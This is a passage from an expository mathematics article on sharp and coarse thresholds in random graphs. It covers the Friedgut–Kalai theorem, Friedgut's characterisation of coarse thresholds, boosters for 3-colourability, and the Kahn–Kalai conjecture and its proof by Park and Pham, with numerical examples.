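Without symmetry, the same steps work with the largest influence, δ, in place of the common one, and give 3^m × m ≥ 1/√δ. The total influence is then at least of order V log(1/δ). The theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial follows in two cases. If δ is more than 1/√N, it far exceeds the theorem's requirement. Otherwise, the total influence is at least of order V log N, and some edge must have at least the average influence, which meets the requirement.

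### The Friedgut–Kalai theorem

Bounding the width of a window requires a bound on the slope at every p in it, not only at p = 1/2. In 1992 Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Katznelson and Linial extended the influence theorem to general product spaces, where the coordinates are independent and each can have any probability distribution. For a random graph, each edge's coordinate can be the uniform random number from the coupling in the first section, with the edge present if its number is at most p. Changing that number can alter the outcome exactly when the edge is pivotal. Therefore, for every p between 0 and 1, some edge has influence at least c f(1 − f)(log N)/N, where the constant c does not depend on p.

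Friedgut and Kalai (1996), in *Every monotone graph property has a sharp threshold*, combined this with symmetry. A graph property depends only on the pattern of connections and not on which vertex has which label. Relabelling the vertices can carry any possible edge to any other, and it changes neither the property nor the probability of any pattern. So all N edges have equal influence. If one of them has influence at least c f(1 − f)(log N)/N, they all do, and the Russo–Margulis lemma gives

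f′(p) ≥ c × f(1 − f) × log N.

The last step integrates this inequality. The derivative of log(f/(1 − f)), the logarithm of the odds, is f′/(f(1 − f)). The log-odds therefore rise at a rate of at least c log N as p increases. Between f = ε and f = 1 − ε they rise by 2 log((1 − ε)/ε), so

width of the window ≤ 2 log((1 − ε)/ε) / (c log N),

which is of order log(1/ε)/log N for small ε. Going from 1% to 99% raises the log-odds by about 9.2, whatever the property. The proof uses no information about the property except that it is monotone and symmetric, and it doesn't require knowing p_c.

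The bound shrinks slowly as the graph grows. Log N is about 13 for a thousand vertices and 27 for a million, so a thousandfold increase in vertices only about halves the bound. The same increase makes the majority property's window a thousand times narrower.

The proof needs only a group of permutations that preserves the property and can move any coordinate to any other, which is a weaker condition than graph symmetry. Tribes meets this condition, since we can permute the tribes and the members within each. With 710 tribes of ten, the probability rises from 1% to 99% as p goes from 0.327 to 0.604. This window of 0.277 is ten times as wide as the window for the majority of the same 7,100 coins, which is about 0.028. No theorem that covers all properties with this kind of symmetry can guarantee a window of smaller order than 1/log N.

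The coins and properties considered so far have two possible outcomes, but a choice between several candidates has more. *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions* (2025) describes an extension by Kalai and Elchanan Mossel to functions with any fixed number of outcomes. Each set of probabilities for the different votes is then a point in the region of possible distributions. Kalai and Mossel showed that the part of this region where a given outcome is neither very likely nor very unlikely has volume at most of order (log log N)/log N.

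### What the bound misses in sparse graphs

The title of Friedgut and Kalai's paper, "Every Monotone Graph Property Has a Sharp Threshold", is true only if "sharp" refers to the absolute width of the window, since the property of having at least one edge has a coarse threshold. The bound on that width is also uninformative in sparse graphs. With a million vertices, 1/log N is about 0.04, which is far larger than the p = 0.000001 at which the giant component appears.

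A sharper inequality for small p comes from work on Russo's approximate zero-one law. Russo had proved in 1982 that a property switches on quickly if no single coordinate has much influence at any p. Michel Talagrand made this quantitative in 1994. Let γ be the largest probability, over all edges, that an edge is both present and pivotal. In the form that Bourgain and Kalai give in *Threshold Intervals under Group Symmetries* (1998), Talagrand's inequality is

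f′(p) ≥ c × f(1 − f) × log(1/γ) / [p(1 − p) log(2/(p(1 − p)))].

It needs no symmetry. The dictator escapes it because γ is then p itself, and the logarithm of 1/γ provides no gain.

For a graph property, Nγ is the average number of present pivotal edges, p f′(p). If this number exceeds √N, the curve is already extremely steep. If not, γ is at most 1/√N and log(1/γ) is at least half of log N. For small p the inequality then says that p f′(p) is at least of order f(1 − f)(log N)/log(1/p). Integrating as before, but over log p, bounds the window by order

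p_c × log(1/p_c)/log N

for fixed ε. This is better than 1/log N by a factor of p_c log(1/p_c). But the threshold is provably sharp only if log(1/p_c)/log N tends to 0, and in sparse graphs it doesn't.

| p_c | log(1/p_c)/log N, a million vertices | The same ratio, 10^12 vertices | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0 |
| 1/log n | 0.097 | 0.061 | 0 |
| 1/√n | 0.256 | 0.253 | 1/4 |
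| (log n)/n | 0.415 | 0.446 | 1/2 |
| 1/n | 0.513 | 0.506 | 1/2 |

The ratio tends to 0 exactly when p_c shrinks more slowly than any power of n, written p_c = n^(−o(1)). *Between the Semi-Random Process and G(n,p)* (2026) states the Friedgut–Kalai theorem with this condition. If p_c is of order n^(−a) for some fixed a > 0, the bound is a constant times p_c, which Bollobás and Thomason had already proved with a much simpler argument.

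The giant component appears at about 1/n and the graph becomes connected at about (log n)/n, so the theorem doesn't establish that either threshold is sharp, though both are. The one-edge property also has a p_c that shrinks like a power of n, but its threshold is coarse. So in this range, neither a property's symmetry nor its p_c determines whether its threshold is sharp or coarse.

### Using the full symmetry of a graph

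For denser graphs, the order 1/log N can be improved, because relabelling vertices is a much richer symmetry than permuting tribes. Permuting the 710 tribes of ten can only turn one complete tribe into another, so a tribe has 710 possible images. A graph with 120 vertices has 7,140 possible edges, almost the same as the number of coins, but any set of ten edges has at least 190 million images under relabelling. The minimum occurs when the ten edges join every pair among five vertices, since there are about 190 million ways to choose five vertices out of 120.

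By symmetry, all the images of a set S have equal weight in the expansion of g. The weights add up to at most 1, so a small set with many images can have only a tiny weight. Bourgain and Kalai used a difficult argument in harmonic analysis to turn this into a better bound on the slope. Let φ(t) be the logarithm of the smallest number of images that any set of t coordinates has. For any fixed τ > 0, their theorem shows that the slope is at least a constant times a·f(1 − f), where a is the largest value of φ(t) that exceeds t^(1+τ) and the constant depends on τ.

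A graph with t edges needs at least about √(2t) vertices, so φ(t) is of order √t × log n as long as t is small compared with n. Ignoring τ, this exceeds t until t reaches about (log n)², where φ(t) is also about (log n)². The window of any monotone graph property is therefore at most of order (log n)^(−2+τ), for every τ > 0. For tribes, when t is the size of one tribe, about log N, φ(t) is also at most about log N. The theorem then gives no improvement on Friedgut and Kalai, as must be the case for this example.

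The property of containing a clique of a given size nearly attains the bound. A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two of them, so a given set of M vertices forms a clique with probability p^(M(M − 1)/2). A change of order 1/M² in p therefore changes the expected number of cliques of size M by a constant factor. For p_c to be near 1/2, M has to be of order log n, which makes the window of order (log n)^(−2).

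With a thousand vertices and p = 1/2, for example, the expected number of cliques on 15 vertices is about 17. Each has 105 edges, so raising p by 1% multiplies the expected number by about 2.8. As p goes from 0.466 to 0.494, the expected number rises from about 0.01 to about 5. The probability of the majority property on the same thousand vertices rises from 1% to 99% while p increases by only 0.003.

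The majority property has a much narrower window because it has even more symmetry. It depends only on the number of edges, so every permutation of the N possible edges preserves it, including those that no relabelling of vertices produces. A group of permutations is called primitive if the coordinates cannot be divided into blocks that the group always moves as wholes, as the symmetries of tribes do. Bourgain and Kalai found that if a primitive group includes all permutations, or all the even ones, the widest window of any property it preserves is of order 1/√N. They also found that every other primitive group preserves some property with a window at least of order (log N)^(−2), so no primitive group has a widest window of an order in between, such as N^(−1/4).

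The same method works for hypergraphs, in which each edge joins r vertices instead of two. For a fixed r, the widest window is about (log N)^(−(1 + 1/(r − 1))), up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. The exponent is −2 for ordinary graphs, −3/2 when edges join three vertices, and −4/3 when they join four. As r increases, it approaches −1, the exponent in the Friedgut–Kalai theorem. OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-written mathematics includes a family of papers on this subject, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as "Uniform influence and sharp thresholds for graph and hypergraph properties".

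The Bourgain–Kalai bound applies near the ends of the window only when the graph is very large. *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (2026), which uses the theorem, points out that the theorem's proof assumes f(1 − f) > 1/log N, a condition missing from the statement. For any fixed ε, the condition holds once N is large enough, but at ε = 1%, log N has to exceed 101, which means a graph with more than 10^22 vertices.

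The theorem also requires 1/p to be at most a power of log N, so it adds nothing to what the Friedgut–Kalai theorem shows about the giant component or connectivity. For sparse graphs, *Sharp thresholds of graph properties, and the k-sat problem* (Friedgut, 1999) instead examines what a property must look like if its threshold is coarse.

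## Why do some properties switch on gradually?

Containing a triangle is one of the simplest properties with a coarse threshold. A graph on n vertices has about n³/6 possible triangles, and each is present with probability p³, so at p = c/n the expected number of triangles is about c³/6. Two triangles that share an edge use five edges on only four vertices, and the expected number of such pairs is about c⁵/(4n), which tends to 0. The triangles in the graph are therefore almost independent of one another, and their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of at least one triangle tends to

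1 − e^(−c³/6).

When p = c/n and n is large, the probability that a random graph contains a triangle is 1% at c ≈ 0.39, 50% at c ≈ 1.61 and 99% at c ≈ 3.02. Going from 1% to 99% takes a 7.7-fold rise in p, however large n is. The giant component appears at c = 1, inside this range, when the probability of a triangle is about 15%. So a sharp threshold and a coarse one can occur at almost the same density.

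An edge that is present is pivotal, in the sense of the previous section, if it belongs to the only triangle in the graph. The average number of present pivotal edges, p f′(p), is therefore about three times the probability that the graph has exactly one triangle. This average never exceeds 3/e, or about 1.1, whereas for a sharp threshold it tends to infinity.

### The densest part of a subgraph

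Let H be a fixed graph with v vertices and e edges. The expected number of copies of H in G(n,p) is of order n^v p^e, which suggests a threshold at n^(−v/e). This is correct for the triangle, but not for any H that contains a subgraph with more edges per vertex than H itself.

One example is a clique on four vertices with a fifth vertex attached by a single edge. This graph has five vertices and seven edges, which suggests a threshold at n^(−5/7). The clique alone has four vertices and six edges, so it appears only at a higher density, about n^(−2/3). With a million vertices and p = n^(−0.7), between the two, the expected number of copies of the five-vertex graph is about 0.66. But the probability that the random graph contains a copy is below 0.3%, because the expected number of four-vertex cliques is only 0.0026. In the rare random graphs that have such a clique, about 250 different edges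 can serve as the attached one, and these graphs account for the whole average.

So the densest part of H determines the threshold. Let m(H) be the largest ratio of edges to vertices in any subgraph of H, including H itself. The threshold for containing H is n^(−1/m(H)). Below it, the expected number of copies of the densest part tends to 0, so H almost never appears. In the other direction, *Sharp asymmetric vertex-Ramsey properties of graphs* (Hancock, Hyde and Kupperschmitt, 2026) quotes the standard bound that if every subgraph of H with an edge has an expected count of at least Φ, then H is absent with probability at most e^(−aΦ) for some constant a > 0.

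A clique is denser than any of its parts, and near the threshold the number of copies of a fixed clique with e edges is approximately Poisson, with a mean proportional to p^e. The one-edge property needs a 458-fold rise in p, as shown in the first section, so a clique with e edges needs a rise by a factor of 458^(1/e).

| Subgraph | Edges | Order of p_c | Rise in p from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
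| Single edge | 1 | n^(−2) | 458-fold |
| Triangle | 3 | n^(−1) | 7.7-fold |
| Clique on 4 vertices | 6 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8-fold |
| Clique on 5 vertices | 10 | n^(−1/2) | 1.8-fold |
| Clique on 10 vertices | 45 | n^(−2/9) | 1.15-fold |

The rise gets smaller as the clique gets larger, but for a clique of fixed size it does not shrink as n grows, so all these thresholds are coarse. The cliques in the previous section had sharp thresholds because their size grew with n.

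The same is true of any property of containing at least one graph from a fixed list. Fleischmann (2024), in *Sharp Thresholds for Ramsey Properties*, gives a short proof. Suppose no graph on the list has more than K edges. Keeping each edge of G(n,p) with probability 1/2 gives G(n,p/2). If G(n,p) contains a graph from the list, all of that graph's edges survive with probability at least 1/2^K, so halving p divides the probability of having the property by at most 2^K. That probability is 1/2 at p_c, so at p_c/2 it is at least 1/2^(K+1) for every n. For triangles this bound is about 6%, and the true value is about 8%.

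### Friedgut's theorem

Not every coarse threshold comes from such a list. Fleischmann's counterexample is the property of being connected and containing a clique on four vertices. A random graph becomes connected at an edge probability of about (log n)/n, far below the n^(−2/3) at which the clique appears. The combined property therefore has the clique's coarse threshold, although no list of small subgraphs can guarantee that a graph is connected. But almost every graph near that threshold is connected, so with probability close to 1, checking only for the clique correctly determines whether a graph has the combined property.

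Friedgut proved that this holds in general. Suppose A is a monotone graph property on n vertices and p f′(p) ≤ c at some p. Then for every ε > 0 there is a list of graphs, each with at most k edges, such that G(n,p) has A exactly when it contains a graph from the list, except with probability at most ε. The bound k depends only on c and ε, not on n or A.

The theorem applies to every coarse threshold. The previous section showed that a threshold is sharp if p f′(p) tends to infinity throughout the window. So if a threshold is coarse, there must be a fixed constant such that, for infinitely many n, p f′(p) is below it at some point in the window. The list describes the property at that p, and a different p or n may need a different list.

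The proof uses the expansion from the previous section, adapted to small p. Each edge's code is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the Russo–Margulis lemma becomes

p(1 − p) f′(p) = Σ |S| ĝ(S)²,

where the sum runs over all sets S of possible edges. If p f′(p) ≤ c, the sets with more than L edges have a total weight of at most c/L. For triangles c is 1.1, so sets with more than 110 edges have at most 1% of the weight. This leaves sets of bounded size, which we can treat as small graphs.

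Most small graphs also contribute very little. By symmetry, all copies of a graph S have equal weight, and Friedgut showed that their total weight is at most 4^L times the expected number of copies. Graphs with a very small expected count are therefore negligible. Longer arguments rule out graphs with a very large expected count and graphs that contain a part denser than the whole. The remaining graphs, which Friedgut called modest, have bounded size, no part denser than the whole, and an expected count between two positive constants. At p = c/n, for example, every component of a modest graph has exactly one cycle, as a triangle does.

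G(n,p) usually contains only a bounded number of modest graphs, because their expected counts are bounded. We can therefore group the outcomes of G(n,p) by the union of the modest graphs they contain. Friedgut showed that the shortened expansion is nearly constant on almost all graphs with the same union. The expansion approximates a function that is always 0 or 1, so this constant must be close to 0 or 1 for unions that together account for nearly all of the probability. The list consists of the unions for which the constant is close to 1.

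The proof also restricts where a coarse threshold can occur. At least one modest graph must exist, since otherwise the expansion would have almost no variance and the outcome would be nearly certain. If that graph has v vertices and e edges, then n^v p^e lies between two positive constants, so p is of order n^(−v/e). A coarse threshold is therefore always a rational power of n, up to a constant factor.

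This settles whether connectivity has a sharp threshold, which the Friedgut–Kalai theorem could not. The p_c for connectivity is about (log n)/n. At p = p_c, n^v p^e is about n^(v−e) (log n)^e, which tends to 0 or to infinity for every choice of v and e, so no modest graph exists and the threshold is sharp. The corollary does not apply to thresholds at a rational power of n, such as the giant component's.

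### Theorems without symmetry

Friedgut's argument uses the symmetry that comes from relabelling vertices. Many random structures have less symmetry, such as a random set of whole numbers in which we look for equally spaced triples. Jean Bourgain proved a version that covers these structures in an appendix to Friedgut's paper. It assumes only N independent coordinates, each present with probability p, and a monotone property whose probability is not close to 0 or 1. If p f′(p) ≤ K, then there is a set of at most a constant times K coordinates such that forcing them all to be present raises the property's probability by at least e^(−CK²), where C is a constant.

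Bourgain's theorem has a weaker conclusion than Friedgut's, because it finds one small set that helps noticeably but does not show that small sets determine the outcome. *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (Hatami, 2010) comes closer to showing that. It proves that every function with small total influence, scaled for p, is close to a pseudo-junta, whether or not the function is monotone. The definition of a pseudo-junta uses a procedure that looks for certain small patterns among the coordinates and reveals every coordinate in the patterns it finds. A function is a pseudo-junta if the revealed coordinates always determine its value and their average number is bounded. The one-edge property is an example, because revealing all the edges that are present settles the outcome, and near p_c the average number of edges is less than one.

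For monotone properties and p ≤ 1/2, forcing some bounded set of coordinates to be present therefore raises the probability to at least 1 − ε, for any fixed ε > 0. The bound on the set's size does not depend on N, but it is enormous. If the property has probability 1/2, ε is 1/2 and 2p(1 − p) f′(p) is at most 1, the bound has about seven trillion digits. For any graph that could exist in practice, the theorem therefore allows the set to include every edge.

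Hatami's theorem still did not provide a list of small structures, as Friedgut's had. *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* (2026) notes that it remained open whether small minimal sets could define the approximating property. Friedgut conjectured in 1999 that they could, even without symmetry, and Liu and Meng proved this in 2026. *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (Filmus and Minzer, 2026) simplified the proof and reduced the bound on the size of each set from 2^(O(K²/ε²)) to 2^(O(K/ε)), which is the best possible form. The list of sets can still be long when there is no symmetry.

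Another approach repairs ordinary hypercontractivity, the inequality that the Friedgut–Kalai theorem relies on. This inequality becomes too weak when p is small because of the dictator, the property that one chosen edge is present. The noise parameter ρ can be 1/√3 at p = 1/2, but it must be at most about p^(1/4) when p is small. At p = 1/1,000,000 that is 0.03, so the smoothing multiplies the coefficient of a three-edge set by about 0.00003.

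Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2021), in *Global hypercontractivity and its applications*, proved an inequality that avoids this problem for global functions, whose values depend little on any small set of coordinates. To measure this dependence, they take the alternating sum of a function g over all settings of a set S, square it, and average over the other coordinates. If the result is at most β times the average of g² for every S, then smoothing with ρ = 1/5 gives

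‖smoothed g‖₄ ≤ β^(1/4) ‖g‖₂,

where ‖g‖_r is the r-th root of the average of |g|^r. The amount of noise no longer depends on p. For the dictator β is 1/p, so the inequality is weak, but for a global function β can stay bounded as p tends to 0.

Keevash and colleagues used this inequality to improve the probability increase guaranteed by Bourgain's theorem from e^(−CK²) to e^(−CK), which is the best possible up to the constant C. They also proved that if p f′(p) is less than K times f(p), then forcing at most CK coordinates to be present raises the probability to at least e^(−CK), however small f(p) was. For example, at p = 0.01/n, a triangle exists with probability of only about one in six million, and K = 3 satisfies the condition. Forcing the three edges of one triangle to be present raises that probability to 1.

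### Using a booster to prove sharpness

These theorems are mostly useful for proving that a threshold is sharp. Fleischmann calls a fixed, bounded set of edges a booster if adding it to G(n,p) noticeably raises the probability of a property. A coarse threshold implies that boosters exist, so we can prove that a threshold is sharp by assuming it is coarse, taking a booster, and showing that adding it cannot noticeably raise the probability.

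Achlioptas and Friedgut (1999), in *A Sharp Threshold for k-Colorability*, did this for graph colouring. A graph is 3-colourable if we can give each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Adding edges to a graph that isn't 3-colourable can't make it 3-colourable, so being non-3-colourable is a monotone property.

With two colours the threshold is coarse. A graph is 2-colourable exactly when it has no cycle of odd length. At p = c/n with c < 1, the number of odd cycles is approximately Poisson with a finite mean. The probability of at least one odd cycle is about 2% at c = 0.5, 25% at c = 0.9 and 56% at c = 0.99, and this probability tends to 1 only as c approaches 1.

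Suppose that the threshold for 3-colourability is coarse. Then for infinitely many n there is a p in the window at which p f′(p) is bounded. Let τ be the probability that G(n,p) is 3-colourable. Friedgut's theorem provides a modest graph H such that adding H at a chosen place reduces this probability from τ to less than τ/3. G(n,p) may well contain a copy of H somewhere already, but adding H at a chosen place is a stronger condition because it forces a particular set of edges to be present.

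H cannot do this by being non-3-colourable itself. The expected number of 3-colourings of G(n,p) tends to 0 once the average degree exceeds about 5.4, so p is at most of order 1/n. At this density, a modest graph has no part with an average degree above 2. Every non-3-colourable graph contains a part in which each vertex has at least three neighbours, so H must be 3-colourable. The argument fails for two colours because a triangle has an average degree of exactly 2 and is not 2-colourable.

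H must therefore lower the probability of 3-colourability through the edges that join it to the rest of the graph. We can extend H to a graph R by choosing a 3-colouring of H, adding a new triangle with one vertex of each colour, and joining each vertex of H to the two triangle vertices that do not have its colour. R has only one 3-colouring, apart from renaming the colours. Since R contains H, adding R lowers the probability at least as much. R has a fixed number of vertices and p is of order 1/n, so the number of edges from R to the rest of the graph is at most some constant M, except with small probability. Each of these edges forbids one colour at one random vertex outside R. So forbidding one colour at each of M random vertices must reduce the probability of 3-colourability from at least τ to at most τ/2.

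Achlioptas and Friedgut then replaced these restrictions with ordinary random edges. Suppose the last restriction forbids red at a random vertex and makes colouring impossible with probability x. Then, on average, a fraction x of the vertices are red in every colouring that the other restrictions allow. An edge between two such vertices also makes colouring impossible, and a random edge joins two of them with probability about x² or more. Each replacement therefore squares the probability at worst. After M replacements, the probability can fall from 1/2 to about 1/2^(2^M), so about M × 2^(2^M) random edges are enough to match the effect of the original M restrictions.

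This number may be huge, but it does not depend on n. The number of edges in G(n,p) varies by about √(Np) from one draw to the next, which is of order √n here. Achlioptas and Friedgut proved that adding far fewer random edges than this barely changes the probability of any monotone property. Even the property of having at least Np edges, whose probability rises most steeply at p, is barely affected. Adding a bounded number of random edges therefore cannot have the effect that the coarse threshold requires, so the threshold must be sharp.

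The proof gives no useful estimate of the window for graphs of ordinary size. Even if M were only 5, the number of replacement edges would be about 21 billion. The random variation in the number of edges exceeds this number only in graphs with more than 10^20 vertices.

The argument is much shorter if the number of colours grows with n, as Noga Alon and Michael Krivelevich pointed out to Achlioptas and Friedgut. Every colour class then contains a vanishing fraction of the vertices. If we place H at random, its vertices almost always have different colours, so the colouring is still valid after we add H's edges.

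Later versions of the criterion compare the booster with random edges directly. In the version Hancock and colleagues use, if the threshold is coarse, then for some ε > 0 and infinitely many n, adding a modest graph at a random place raises the property's probability by at least ε more than adding an independent copy of G(n,εp) does. The threshold is therefore sharp if the extra random edges always help about as much as the modest graph. Hancock and colleagues applied this to properties such as having a red clique on four vertices or a blue triangle however we colour the vertices red and blue. They proved that this property's threshold is sharp and of order n^(−8/15), another case of a sharp threshold at a rational power of n.

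### Sharp, but where?

Achlioptas and Friedgut proved that there is a sequence d_3(n) such that, for every fixed ε > 0, G(n,p) is with high probability 3-colourable at p = (d_3(n) − ε)/n and with high probability not 3-colourable at p = (d_3(n) + ε)/n. The theorem does not give the value of d_3(n), which simulations and non-rigorous calculations from physics put near 4.69. Achlioptas and Friedgut believed that d_3(n) converges as n grows but could not prove it, so their theorem leaves open the possibility that the window keeps narrowing while its centre moves back and forth between two average degrees.

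Even so, a sharp threshold can turn a weak bound on probability into a strong one. Suppose we can show that a random graph with average degree d is 3-colourable with probability at least 1% for all large n. Then d cannot exceed the threshold d_3(n) by any fixed amount, so at any fixed average degree below d the graph is 3-colourable with high probability.

*Property B for random non-uniform hypergraphs* (Ryn and Kozik, 2026) uses the same step for hypergraphs with edges of several sizes. The task is to colour the vertices with two colours so that every edge contains both. The paper gives each edge with k vertices the weight 2^(−k) and considers hypergraphs whose total weight per vertex is a fixed percentage below (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. If all the edges are large enough, a calculation with the average and variance of the number of valid colourings shows that one exists with probability above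 a fixed positive constant. A sharp-threshold argument modelled on Friedgut's then shows that this probability is nearly 1.

Random k-SAT is the problem of satisfying many random constraints on yes-or-no variables, and it made Friedgut's theorem widely known. Friedgut proved in a 1999 paper that the threshold is sharp, but his result allowed its position to depend on n. Finding the location took much longer. Perkins describes the later proof by Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun that the position converges when each constraint involves enough variables.

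## Can counting alone locate a threshold?

Achlioptas and Friedgut proved that 3-colourability has a sharp threshold without finding where it is. The Kahn–Kalai conjecture, now a theorem, estimates the threshold's location, p_c, to within a logarithmic factor for every monotone property, but it gives no information about sharpness. It holds for both the one-edge property, whose threshold is coarse, and connectivity, whose threshold is sharp. Location and sharpness are easy to confuse, partly because Gil Kalai's name is also attached to the Friedgut–Kalai theorem, which bounds the width of a threshold window.

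### Covers and their cost

A cover of a property is a list of edge sets such that every graph with the property contains at least one set on the list. For the property of containing a triangle, the list of all possible triangles is a cover, and so is the list of all single edges. The cost of a cover at p is the expected number of its sets that G(n,p) contains. A set S of |S| edges is present with probability p^|S|, so

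cost = Σ p^|S|,

where the sum runs over the sets on the list. A property is p-small if some cover of it costs at most 1/2 at p. The expectation threshold, q, is the largest p at which the property is p-small.

Proving that q ≤ p_c is easy. Some cover has sets whose probabilities of appearing in G(n,q) add up to at most 1/2. If G(n,q) has the property, it contains at least one set in that cover. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so f(q) ≤ 1/2. Since f increases with p and equals 1/2 at p_c, q cannot be above p_c.

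Every cover therefore gives a lower bound on p_c, and q is the best such bound. For triangles, one cover is the list of all single edges. The expected number of edges in the graph reaches 1/2 at about p = 1/n², so this bound is far too low to be useful. Another cover is the list of all triangles. Their expected number reaches 1/2 at about p = 1.44/n, and the true p_c is about 1.61/n.

These definitions apply beyond graphs, to any collection of N elements that are each present independently with probability p, such as coins or the edges of a hypergraph.

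### When the expected count misleads

If the expected number of copies of a structure is tiny, the structure is probably absent. But a large expected number doesn't mean the structure is probably present. Park (2023), in *Threshold phenomena for random discrete structures*, compares this to a lottery with a prize of 10^1000 dollars and a 10^(−100) chance of winning. The expected winnings are enormous, but a ticket almost never wins.

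The previous section had an example of this, a four-vertex clique with a fifth vertex attached by a single edge. With a million vertices, the list of all copies of this five-vertex graph gives a lower bound on p_c of only 0.00006. Every copy contains a four-vertex clique, so the list of all four-vertex cliques is also a cover. It gives a lower bound of 0.00015, close to the true value of about 0.00016.

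For any fixed graph, some list of this kind gives the right order of magnitude. The answer is less obvious when the structure grows with n, as a cycle through every vertex does. To show that such a structure is likely to appear, we have to rule out that a few exceptional graphs account for most of the average, and for many structures this took decades.

### The conjecture and the theorem

In 2006 Kahn and Kalai conjectured that q is never far below p_c, with p_c at most K × q × log N for some constant K that works for every monotone property. They doubted it, writing that "it would probably be more sensible to conjecture that it is *not* true". According to Quanta Magazine's *Elegant Six-Page Proof Reveals the Emergence of Random Structure*, they spent their effort looking for a counterexample.

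Park and Pham (2022) proved a stronger form in *A proof of the Kahn-Kalai conjecture*:

p_c ≤ K × q × log ℓ.

Here ℓ is the number of edges in the largest minimal structure or 2, whichever is larger. A minimal structure is a set of edges that has the property but loses it if we remove any edge. For containing a triangle, ℓ is 3. For connectivity, it is n − 1, because the minimal connected graphs are trees.

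Replacing N with ℓ makes the bound much tighter for small structures. For the property of containing a fixed graph, log ℓ is a constant, so p_c and q differ by at most a constant factor. This recovers the rule that the densest part of a fixed graph determines its threshold. With log N instead, the bound would be too high by a factor that grows with n.

The constant K is modest. Bell (2022), in *The Park–Pham Theorem with Optimal Convergence Rate*, proved that

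p_c ≤ 8q log₂(2ℓ),

and Tran and Vu (2023), in *A short proof of Kahn-Kalai conjecture*, reduced the 8 to just under 4 for large ℓ.

The theorem is most useful when p_c is small. For the majority property with N = 10,000, the list of all sets of 5,001 edges shows that q is at least 0.25. Bell's upper bound on p_c is then at least 26, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. *When do the Kahn-Kalai Bounds Provide Nontrivial Information?* (2024) shows that the theorem does not always improve on the trivial bound p_c < 1.

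### Perfect matchings and the logarithm

A perfect matching is a set of edges that meets every vertex exactly once, so n has to be even. The complete graph on n vertices has (n − 1)(n − 3)…1 perfect matchings, or about √2 (n/e)^(n/2) by Stirling's formula. Each has n/2 edges, so the expected number in G(n,p) is about

√2 (np/e)^(n/2).

This expected number rises abruptly, passing 1/2 just below p = e/n. With a thousand vertices, it is about 0.009 when p is 1% below e/n and about 200 when p is 1% above. We can use the spread measures of the next section to show that no other cover gives a noticeably better lower bound, so q is about e/n.

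But a perfect matching needs every vertex to have an edge, and G(n,p) almost always has isolated vertices until p reaches about (log n)/n. Suppose again that n is 1,000, and let p = 2e/n, twice the density at which the expected count starts to rise sharply. The expected number of perfect matchings is then about 5 × 10^150. But the graph has about four isolated vertices on average, and the probability that it has none is less than 2%. The probability of a perfect matching is therefore below 2%, and the average number of matchings comes almost entirely from rare graphs.

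Erdős and Rényi proved that the threshold for a perfect matching is of order (log n)/n. For a thousand vertices, p_c is about 0.0073, which is 2.7 times e/n. For a million vertices, it is about 5.2 times e/n. The ratio grows in proportion to log n, so the logarithm cannot be removed from the theorem in general.

A cover made of the edges at a single vertex does not account for isolated vertices. The n − 1 possible edges at any vertex form a cover, since every perfect matching uses one of them, but the cost of this cover is (n − 1)p, which passes 1/2 at about p = 1/(2n). A perfect matching needs an edge at all n vertices at once, while the cost of each such cover concerns only one vertex.

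Kahn and Kalai give a simpler example with the same difficulty, a reversed form of the tribes property. Suppose there are 1,000 tribes of 1,000 coins each, and the property is that every tribe has at least one head. A minimal structure consists of one coin from each tribe. There are 1,000^1,000 of these, so the expected number that are all heads is (1,000p)^1,000, which passes 1/2 just below p = 0.001. But each tribe has no heads with probability about e^(−1,000p), and the probability that all 1,000 tribes have a head reaches 1/2 only at p = 0.0073.

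With m tribes of k coins, q is about 1/k and p_c is about (ln m)/k when m and k are large. Since ℓ = m, the ratio of p_c to q is about 0.69 log₂ ℓ. The best possible constant for large ℓ, with logarithms to base 2, is therefore between about 0.69 and 4. Kahn and Kalai based several of their conjectures on the idea that the ratio is never much larger than in this example.

### Building the structure in rounds

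The following proof of the upper bound is nearly complete and uses Bell's version, which has explicit constants. We call the minimal structures targets and take s slightly larger than q, so that for every cover, the sum of s^|S| over its sets S is more than 1/2. We want to show that a random set of 8sN log₂(2ℓ) elements contains a target with probability above 1/2. We choose this set in rounds of 8sN new elements.

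Let W be the set from the first round and S any target. W usually contains very little of S, so we can't expect it to contain all of S. Park and Pham therefore allow a switch to a different target. Among the targets that use only elements of W and S, they choose one with the fewest elements outside W. Those outside elements form the fragment of S, called T. They all belong to S, because every element of the chosen target is in W or S.

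For example, suppose S is the triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3, and W contains none of its edges. If W contains the edges from vertex 4 to 2 and to 3, then W is missing only the edge between 2 and 3 from the triangle on 2, 3 and 4. The fragment is that one edge, rather than all three edges of S.

Call a fragment large if it has more than ℓ/2 elements. The main step is to show that a list of all the large fragments is very cheap. More precisely, for each size t, the fragments with t elements have a total cost at s of at most

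C(ℓ,t)/8^t

on average over the choice of W, where C(ℓ,t) is the number of ways to choose t things from ℓ.

To prove this, let w = 8sN be the size of W. We count the possible pairs of W and T by first choosing their union, Z, which has w + t elements. There are at most (N/w)^t = 1/(8s)^t times as many sets of size w + t as sets of size w. We then choose which t elements of Z form T. There would be far too many possibilities if T could be any t elements of Z.

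The minimality of T rules out nearly all of them. Z contains at least one target, the one whose missing part is T. We pick a target inside Z by a rule that depends only on Z. Its elements all come from W and T, so its missing part lies inside T. They also all come from W and S, and no target built from W and S has a missing part smaller than T, so the missing part must be all of T. The target we picked therefore contains T, and since it has at most ℓ elements, there are at most C(ℓ,t) possibilities for T. Multiplying the number of pairs by s^t, the contribution of each fragment, and dividing by the number of choices for W gives the bound.

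If ℓ is 100, the large fragments have an average total cost of at most about 10^(−17). The same bound for fragments with a single element is 100/8 = 12.5, so this argument can't give a low-cost cover of the small fragments. Instead, they become the targets for the second round. If a later set contains one of them, its union with W contains an original target.

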